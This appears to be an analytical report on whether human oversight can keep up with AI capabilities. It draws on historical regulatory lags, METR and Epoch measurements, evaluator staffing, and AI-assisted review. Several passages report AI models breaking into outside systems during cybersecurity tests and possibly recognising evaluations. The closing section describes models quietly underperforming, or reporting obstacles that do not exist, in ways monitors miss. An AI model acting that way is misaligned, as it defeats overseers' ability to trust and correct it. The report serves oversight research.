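Digital forensics and derivatives drop out at years 15 and 19, so only one case remains at year 31. The estimate stays at half from year 12 to year 31, so the median could be anywhere between them, and a common convention takes the midpoint, 21.5 years. The missing lags turned out to be 29 and 38 years, which brought the median to 20.5. The midpoint came close to that figure partly by luck, but leaving out the two unfinished cases would have cut the estimate nearly in half, to 11.5 years, the median of the remaining lags of 3, 11, 12 and 31 years.

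The problem is far worse for adequate capacity, because drug review is the only case with good evidence of reaching it. That took 63 years, counting from the start of drug review in 1938, or nine years, counting from the fee law of 1992. A forecaster who counted from 1992 and discarded the unfinished cases would conclude that overseers catch up in nine years.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is very different. With the 1992 start, recombinant DNA drops out after five years, so five cases remain at year nine, when drug review succeeds. The share still waiting then falls to 80 per cent and stays there until year 41, where the figures end. It never reaches half, so the method gives no median. With the 1938 start, the share is still 100 per cent in year 41 and falls to zero in year 63, when drug review, the only case still under observation, succeeds. The median is therefore 63 years, but it depends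 on a single case. Both versions suggest a median of more than about 40 years.

By year 41 the estimate depends on one or two cases, so it is safer to look at year 28, when there is evidence from five. If half of all technologies had adequate oversight within 28 years, the chance that none of five would have it is 1 in 32, or 3 per cent. If drug review counts as a nine-year success, the chance of one success or none is 6 in 32, or 19 per cent. A median lag above 28 years is therefore likely, but how likely depends a good deal on the year from which one measures the FDA's lag.

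The method also assumes that cases that drop out would have gone on like the others. Recombinant DNA dropped out because NIH relaxed its rules, so its overseers may have been closer to keeping up than most. The method further assumes that overseers who reach adequate capacity keep it, but they can lose it. Nuclear regulators may have kept up with the few reactors of the 1950s, then fallen behind when orders multiplied in the 1960s.

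### Which cases belong together?

A technology belongs to many classes, and the forecast for it depends on which class is used. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects theories that treat probability as a degree of belief, and other rival theories too, although many regard it as a defect of those that define probability as a frequency. A forecaster therefore cannot avoid it by relying on judgment instead of statistics.

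Kahneman and Tversky used the example of books to show why choosing a comparison group is difficult. A publisher could compare a new book with others by the same author, which are similar but few, or with all hardback novels, which are many but varied. The oversight cases offer even fewer groups to choose from, and the groups' medians still differ widely.

| Reference class | Lags to a binding duty | Median |
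|---|---|---|
| All six technologies | 3, 11, 12, 29, 31, 38 | 20.5 |
| Technologies in use since 1970 or later | 3, 11, 29, 38 | 20 |
| Evidence for police and courts | 11, 38 | 24.5 |
| Experts available from the start | 3, 11, 12 | 11 |
| Experts had to be found or trained | 29, 31, 38 | 31 |

The pattern in the last two rows is weaker evidence than it looks. If early expertise made no difference, the three cases that had it would also be the three fastest only one time in 20. But anyone who sorts the cases after seeing the lags can find some feature that separates fast from slow. Derivatives also fit the pattern for a reason other than expertise, since supervisors had their specialists by 1994 but Congress waited another 16 years. Dating the duty on derivatives from 1992 eliminates the pattern.

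More data would help only up to a point. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. For a single forecast, the best available remedy is to write down the criteria for similarity before looking at any lags, calculate the answer for several classes, and publish all the answers. If they range from 11 to 31 years, that spread is part of the forecast. Cantarelli and colleagues describe variants that give more weight to the most similar past cases. With six cases, however, the answer would depend largely on weights the forecaster chose by judgment.

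### The successes nobody remembers

A reference class can also be biased by which cases people notice. Kahneman and Tversky warned that experts tend to recall surprising and memorable cases. In oversight, the memorable cases are mostly failures. The three faster cases in the table only partly correct for this, because they are famous too.

If historians found three more overlooked technologies that came under a binding duty within five years, the median for that milestone would fall from 20.5 years to 11. Three such cases are plausible, since quick successes attract little attention.

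The result for adequate capacity is somewhat harder to overturn. It would take three to five forgotten successes, depending on how drug review is timed, for half the cases to have reached adequate capacity within 28 years. Each would also need several years of figures showing that checking kept up with demand, and such figures are rare even for well-studied technologies.

The remedy is to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. Cantarelli and colleagues report advice to assemble a large pool of past projects and then select from it by stated criteria. For oversight, a researcher could take every agency above some rank in Anderson-Samways and colleagues' list of American regulators and date all five milestones for each. That list contains only agencies that still exist, so the researcher would also need to add technologies that no agency ever took responsibility for and record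 them as unfinished.

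## AI capabilities and the people who oversee them in 2026

AI is an unfinished case. Several groups measure how fast its capabilities are growing, and many of the people who oversee it can be counted. Hardly anyone measures how much checking it needs, which determines whether the overseers can keep up.

### The time horizon

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of their progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent *time horizon* as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model has an estimated 50 per cent chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human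 time.

The curve has the form p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 50 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task, an 80 per cent chance of completing a half-hour task, and a 20 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour task.

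The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though people often misread it as how long an AI can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 50 per cent success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks around that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

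The growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives three doubling times, from which yearly growth can be calculated.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The middle figure has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which is equivalent to 5-fold to 11-fold growth a year. The last figure covers the shortest period, so a few unusual models could change it considerably.

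METR was already running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set would take a person eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of those. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

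Outside analysts have mostly confirmed the trend but not the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error in those task times could still make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Models' horizons passed through that range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the growth in horizons since 2023 was easier to achieve than it looks.

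A more serious objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. METR itself says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. The time horizon is therefore better evidence of rapid improvement than of what models can do unsupervised in an office.

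### The Epoch index and METR's Anthropic estimate

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends less on any one set of tasks, because it combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Other models have improved by 6 points a year.

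In June 2026, ProPakistani reported a record score of 161, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The record rose 13 points in less than five months, nearly as much as the earlier trend would have added in a year. Two record scores are a poor basis for inferring a new trend. Points on the index also have no natural meaning, so a model that scores 174 is not necessarily 8 per cent more capable than one that scores 161.

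METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of results.

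| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The figure is lower when other developers' models are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

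Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of it. However, the measured gains are mostly on tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI likewise found that the acceleration across the industry was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train models on the result.

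If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes roughly as much progress on such tasks in one year as it used to make in two. Overseers would have to replace a test after one year if it would have stayed hard for two at the earlier pace.

### Why capability is not oversight load

None of these measures shows how much checking AI needs. A mediocre model that decides a million benefit claims needs far more checking than a very capable model that nobody uses.

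A simple estimate of the yearly checking load is the number of uses times the share that someone ought to check times the hours each check takes. Suppose a company's use of AI quadruples in a year. Its new model makes fewer mistakes, so the company can safely check half as large a share of the work. But the model also does longer jobs, which take three times as long to check. The load then grows by 4 × ½ × 3, or sixfold. If the jobs had stayed the same length, it would only have doubled.

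The number of models matters too. Epoch AI ranked 198 of them in June 2026. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, because it has to choose suitable software for the model, complete about 1,000 runs, and check them for cheating. A team measuring one model at a time could finish 26 to 52 a year. METR says it sometimes skips a model because its capacity is limited, and in the spring of 2026 it had no time horizons for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

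The growth in use is harder to measure. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Revenue is only a rough measure of use, because use grows faster than revenue if prices fall, and a company can earn more by selling more expensive models for the same work.

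Models that act on their own leave much more to check. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched its records for similar cases. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no further incidents as serious as the four.

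At one minute per transcript and 1,600 working hours per person a year, reading all 481 million transcripts would take about 5,000 people a full year. Even the 9.2 million would take 96 people. People could not have done this search by hand, so they had to trust an automated one, even though an earlier automated search had missed something important.

Some results are also much harder to check than others. A program can be run against its tests, but no test can show whether a model would behave well in a situation it has never met. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may have hidden capabilities and may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, all its test results are harder to interpret. In this respect, more capable models take more work to oversee even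 if they are used no more often.

### Counting the overseers

Governments have set up specialist bodies quickly, but they are small. Britain's AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 by the end of 2025. The institute roughly doubled its technical staff each year, mainly by hiring existing experts, whereas the FDA's drug review staff grew far more slowly after 1992. The institute has about £66 million a year. It tests models by agreement with the companies because the government gave it no legal power to demand access or stop a release.

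The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It too was called the AI Safety Institute, until June 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, roughly an eighth of the British institute's yearly budget. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before and after release, but the agreements are voluntary.

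The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that develop general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require companies to restrict or withdraw them. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission planned in May 2024 for the office to have more than 140 staff, and in 2025 it had more than 125. Only some of them examine models, since the office also promotes European AI research and the use of AI in industry.

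| Body | Size | Access and powers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025), £66 million a year | Tests by agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million (2024) | Tests by agreement |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff (2025) | Can demand information, evaluate models and, through the Commission, impose fines |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Six people (October 2026) | Employee-like access by agreement, can publish but not give orders |

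Stein and colleagues roughly estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. The EU's office would fall short of that even if everyone in it audited models.

Much of the remaining expertise is in small non-profits and research firms. METR received a $17 million grant in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who use or train them. Neither has any legal authority over AI companies.

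The public bodies also rely on these groups. METR says it works with the British institute, belongs to a NIST consortium on AI safety, and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. Adding up the staff and outside advisers of every organisation would therefore count some people more than once.

Stephen McAleese measures the wider field of AI safety research by listing its organisations and estimating their staff. He counted about 400 people in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*), an increase of 40 per cent a year. The number doing technical work rose from 300 to 600, or 26 per cent a year. Most of these people do research rather than check particular systems, and some work for the companies that need checking, so they are better seen as people overseers can recruit.

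### Evaluators inside the companies

Until late 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model or read what a company chose to send them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outsiders continuing access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work on those terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use the company's equipment and work in its offices. Anthropic compares them to examiners who work inside large banks.

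This arrangement exists because Anthropic will not publish evidence about risk that is commercially sensitive or could help criminals. An evaluator can read that evidence and tell the public what it implies. Anthropic says that evaluators should be expert and independent, and should not own shares in the company. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, though METR has the widest access.

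In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an evaluator to delay publication.

Critics doubt that any of this amounts to oversight. In September, before the details were known, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had only the authority the company chose to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

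The comparison with banking supports Gyges on authority. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order it to change. METR can only publish its findings and, if the company ends the arrangement, say so. But METR's reports have not been lenient, which weakens the critics' case against its independence.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI-driven research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the models. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and that people tend to misjudge how much AI speeds up their work.

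Anthropic concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not sure that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

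Because capability is changing fastest, it matters why a model's risk is low. If the risk is low because the model can't do much harm, that reason no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, whereas tests that have shown one model is safe might also work on the next.

The three reviewers in October worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication, though it made no redactions.

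METR's November assessment had far better access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks, or a little over half a year's work for one person. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

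The access showed outsiders that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, the company had told the public that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company considered it "plausible" that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the private figures that the factor was 1.97.

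The number mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the faster progress to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low but said they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought so too. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models.

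The public could not check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say which of its conclusions rested on redacted evidence, but readers still have to trust METR on those conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should demand the full report.

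Few people do this work. METR's November update on capabilities lists eleven contributors. Two of them, Nikola Jurkovic and Beth Barnes, are also two of the three people credited on the October review. If METR must send people to both Anthropic and OpenAI while it updates its public tests, it will have fewer people for each task unless it hires more.

### AI on the five milestones

The length of each lag depends on the starting date chosen for AI. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a convenient start for the general-purpose models that most overseers now worry about. But by 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court had ruled on a case in which the sentencing judge considered a computer-generated risk score whose maker kept the method secret. Counting such scores as AI adds at least six years to each lag in the table.

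| Milestone | Position in early December 2026 | Lag from November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First dedicated specialists | Reached in Britain in November 2023 | 1 year |
| Agreed standards | Partial | 4+ years |
| Binding duty, EU | Reached in August 2026, when the power to fine began | Nearly 4 years |
| Binding duty, California | Reached in January 2026, for disclosure and reporting | 3 years |
| Binding duty, US federal law | Not reached | 4+ years |
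| Adequate capacity | Not shown anywhere | 4+ years |

Standards are most developed for the mechanics of testing. METR now runs its tasks on Inspect, a free program that the British institute developed and many other evaluators use. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models, and most leading American developers signed at least part of it. Under the code, companies are expected to assess serious risks but can decide much of the method themselves.

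There is no agreement on how to test for the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk about auditors "verifying" safety claims. DNA laboratories were in a similar position around 1990, when they had written procedures but scientists still disagreed about the statistics.

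The EU's rules require developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law did not create inspectors to examine models. New York's similar law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

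Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. The newsletter Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
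| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some harm their models cause |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to giving evaluators the authority of a bank examiner. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not have begun until mid-2028. Until then, American developers' main federal commitments are voluntary. For example, Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent evaluators.

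### Courts and AI-generated evidence

Judges are already ruling on evidence that AI produced or altered, without waiting for new legislation. In 2024 the defence in a Washington state murder case, *State v. Puloka*, offered a phone video that someone had sharpened with AI software. The judge applied the *Frye* test and excluded the video because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the method. The software had added detail that the camera never recorded. Unlike in the first DNA trials, a specialist was there to explain the problem.

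Disputes over fake evidence are about whether a recording is genuine rather than whether a method is reliable. In 2025 a California judge dismissed a civil case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. The judge noticed that the face barely moved and the expressions repeated, clues that better software will remove. Louisiana passed a law the same year requiring lawyers to take reasonable care to verify evidence before they offer it, but the law cannot provide a dependable way to do so.

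The federal committee that drafts rules of evidence considered a rule on deepfakes but decided to hold it in reserve, partly because courts had seen few deepfakes. It did propose Rule 707, which covers machine-generated evidence. An expert who testifies about an analysis must show that it rests on sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. Someone who submits a program's output without an expert may avoid that test. Rule 707 would hold the output to the same standard as expert testimony, with an exemption for simple scientific instruments.

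Supporters see the proposal as closing a loophole. The Justice Department voted against publishing it, and some critics fear that it would encourage lawyers to do without experts. A judge would then have to assess the program without an expert witness to question, which is harder than the task that Rehnquist worried about in *Daubert*.

The public comment period for Rule 707 ended on 16 February 2026, and the rule was not in force that December. The Supreme Court must send any new rule to Congress by 1 May of the year it takes effect, and the rule can take effect no earlier than 1 December of that year. Rule 707 therefore cannot take effect before December 2027, five years after the release of ChatGPT.

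## How far AI can do the overseers' work

Past lags may be a poor guide to AI oversight, because AI can do some of the checking itself. Better chemistry let each DNA analyst finish more cases, but people still had to interpret the results and look for mistakes. An AI model can read an analyst's report, search it for errors and draft questions about it. If this help raised each overseer's output fast enough, oversight could keep up with the workload even though the number of experts grows slowly.

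How much AI can raise output depends on the share of the work it can take over. Suppose a case takes an examiner ten hours: eight to read the documents and two to decide what they mean. If AI makes the reading ten times as fast, the case takes 2.8 hours, and the examiner can finish about 3.6 times as many. If the reading took no time at all, the gain would still be only fivefold, because the two hours of judgment remain. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, output rises by a factor of

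1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s).

If the load doubles every year, it will cancel out a fivefold gain in about two years and four months. After that, the agency has to hire many more people or let AI make some of the judgments too.

Whether it can safely do the latter depends on how hard those judgments are to check. Some answers, such as a completed sudoku, take far less work to check than to produce. Others, such as an opinion that a bank is sound, are hard to check because a wrong answer looks much like a right one.

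### Proofs that a computer can check

Work in mathematics is among the easiest to check. A proof written in the formal language Lean spells out every step. A program confirms that each step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

In the last week of October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must set n variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It states that every method of solving the puzzle takes at least 2 to the power cn time in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of roughly n × log log n ÷ √(log n), which shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows.

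Specialists absorbed the result quickly. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post that Wednesday on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow already listed simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. Fortnow had not verified OpenAI's proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. OpenAI also arranged for three complexity theorists to verify and study the proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had introduced the hypothesis in 1999.

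A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof, *An elementary refutation of ETH*. In its statement on AI use, quoted by Cook (2026), they said they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible constructions, but that the main ideas were their own. In this case, AI helped people understand a result as well as produce it.

The computer check left theorists with more work to do. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis, and Bill Gasarch had just co-written a book about such results. They have lost that support but could still be true, so someone has to examine them again.

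### Checking that the right theorem was proved

OpenAI's other big announcement that week, a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, needed more human checking. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported that in early November the committee was checking that the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones.

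A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that people have stated the theorem correctly. The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

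All this took about a month. The committee announced on 9 November that it was putting the proof online (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*) and reported on 25 November that it had finished checking this first submission. Geneticists took about four years to settle their dispute over DNA statistics, but they first had to collect data from many populations, whereas the committee had everything it needed in the files.

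Even so, the committee could not check everything as it arrived. Its decision to withhold the proof during the review was controversial, and its members concluded that the physics community should set the policy on such delays. On 25 November they released the rest of OpenAI's material, marking each item as unassessed. Other researchers had also sent in work on Yang–Mills theory. The committee could not promise to review it all, and it planned to recruit more experts.

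### Twice as many papers

The strain is easier to measure at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. In November 2026, STOC's public list for its 2027 edition showed 1,665 submissions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives "~800 submissions" for the 2025 and 2026 editions. That must mean about 800 each, because the organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. Submissions roughly doubled in a year, even though the organisers had limited each author to five papers.

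Other conferences have had similar increases. SODA, which covers algorithms, received 50 per cent more papers for its 2027 edition than for the previous one, and ITCS, another theory conference, received 66 per cent more. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000.

STOC's programme committee has 99 members, so an equal split would make each responsible for about 17 papers. They can send papers to outside reviewers, but those reviewers come from the same small field. AI has made it easier to write a paper, but it hasn't made it equally easy to decide whether the paper is new, important or clearly explained.

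STOC's organisers particularly worry that people can now use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem or the solution. The conference is partly for researchers to learn from each other, and they can learn little from an author who cannot answer basic questions. The *Author Video Instructions* therefore require a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the work. Reviewers do not have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

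Watching all 1,665 videos once, at 25 minutes each, would take about 694 hours, or seven hours per committee member. This check would take fairly little time, but it probably wouldn't be very reliable. An author could rehearse an explanation that AI had written, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask a question.

The organisers have also made it easier for reviewers to use AI. All submissions are public, so a reviewer can put one into a language model without breaching confidentiality. Reviewers must still judge the work themselves and disclose how they used AI. The organisers describe the rules as experiments, and authors will not receive decisions until 1 February 2027, according to STOC's call for papers.

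### Regulators with fewer people

Financial regulators have also turned to AI, but there is little evidence so far of how much it helps. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) was already short of staff when it took on the swaps market. *CFTC Turns to AI as Staff Shrinks, Commodities Trading Evolves* (2026) reports that the agency's full-time staff has since fallen by 23 per cent, from 708 at the end of the 2024 fiscal year to about 543 in April 2026.

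Even with an unchanged workload, each remaining CFTC employee would have had to do 30 per cent more. DNA laboratories took about three years to achieve a similar increase. But the CFTC's workload was also growing, because it was dealing with more digital assets and with prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events.

The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, told a House committee in April that the agency was running "more efficiently and effectively than ever before" and using tools "from AI to automation" to police its markets. In his prepared remarks, *Testimony Of CFTC Chairman Michael S. Selig Before The U.S. House Committee* (Selig, 2026), he promised better surveillance tools but did not mention AI. He made the claims about AI when answering lawmakers' questions.

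Those answers suggest that the CFTC had only begun to use AI. FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims* reports that the agency's AI inventory listed just three uses. Selig said that Microsoft's office software "will allow our staff to start incorporating AI into their workflows". Six months later, the agency was still building its market-policing system, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. The claim of greater efficiency is hard to test because neither Selig's testimony nor FedScoop's account of the hearing gives figures for investigations completed or misconduct found per employee.

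Critics in Congress do not believe it. Representative Andrea Salinas warned at the hearing that understaffing had left regulators unable to keep pace, according to her office's *Rep. Andrea Salinas Questions CFTC Chairman During House Committee on Agriculture Hearing* (2026). In July a senior Senate Democrat said the cuts could hamper enforcement and asked the congressional watchdog to investigate, Reuters reported in *Senate Democrat calls for probe of US derivatives regulator's staff cuts* (2026). Selig called reports that the agency lacked resources "fake news". But its 2027 budget proposal provides for 650 full-time posts, about 100 more than its headcount in April, so even the agency does not seem to expect software to replace everyone who left.

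Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is also preparing to take over the supervision of about 60,000 businesses' controls against money laundering, in addition to the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it already regulates. About two dozen professional bodies currently share this work, so most of it is being transferred rather than created. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the FCA plans to use generative AI to speed up authorisations and sort the information it receives from firms.

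In June the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said the regulator was also exploring AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. The FCA has a billion rows of market data a day to examine, far too many for people to check without software. The useful comparison is therefore between AI agents and older surveillance programs, counting the misconduct each one misses as well as the alerts it produces.

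Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that other regulators are already using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications. Screening suits AI because an investigator can look into an alert before anyone acts on it. Missed cases are much harder to notice, though, because they produce no alert.

### When a model hides poor work

An overseer who uses AI to check other AI has to know whether the AI doing the checking is trying its best. A model that objects to some of its work might quietly do it badly instead of refusing openly, for example by abandoning a solution that works or reporting an obstacle that does not exist. A monitor that looks for forbidden actions could easily miss this, because deliberately poor work looks much like an honest failure.

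A developer could look for such behaviour by giving a model the same coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. In an invented example, the model completes 16 per cent of the tasks in the capabilities version but only 10 per cent in the safety version.

That gap would show that the model did worse on one version, but not why. The model might object to the work, or the wording of the safety version might confuse it.

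A single failed task would not reveal the problem, because this model fails most of the items even in the capabilities version. The developer would need about 490 independent items in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 16 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would also need a way to grade the answers. Overseers often use an assistant because they don't have the answers, and in those cases they cannot run this test on the work itself.

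Researchers also try to detect such behaviour by looking inside the model, an approach called *interpretability*. Its most ambitious aim, a complete account of how a neural network produces its output, has proved difficult. Partial methods are easier, such as training a simple program to recognise patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany known cases of deception. But the program can miss a new kind of deception if it produces different patterns.

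### What an imperfect monitor can do

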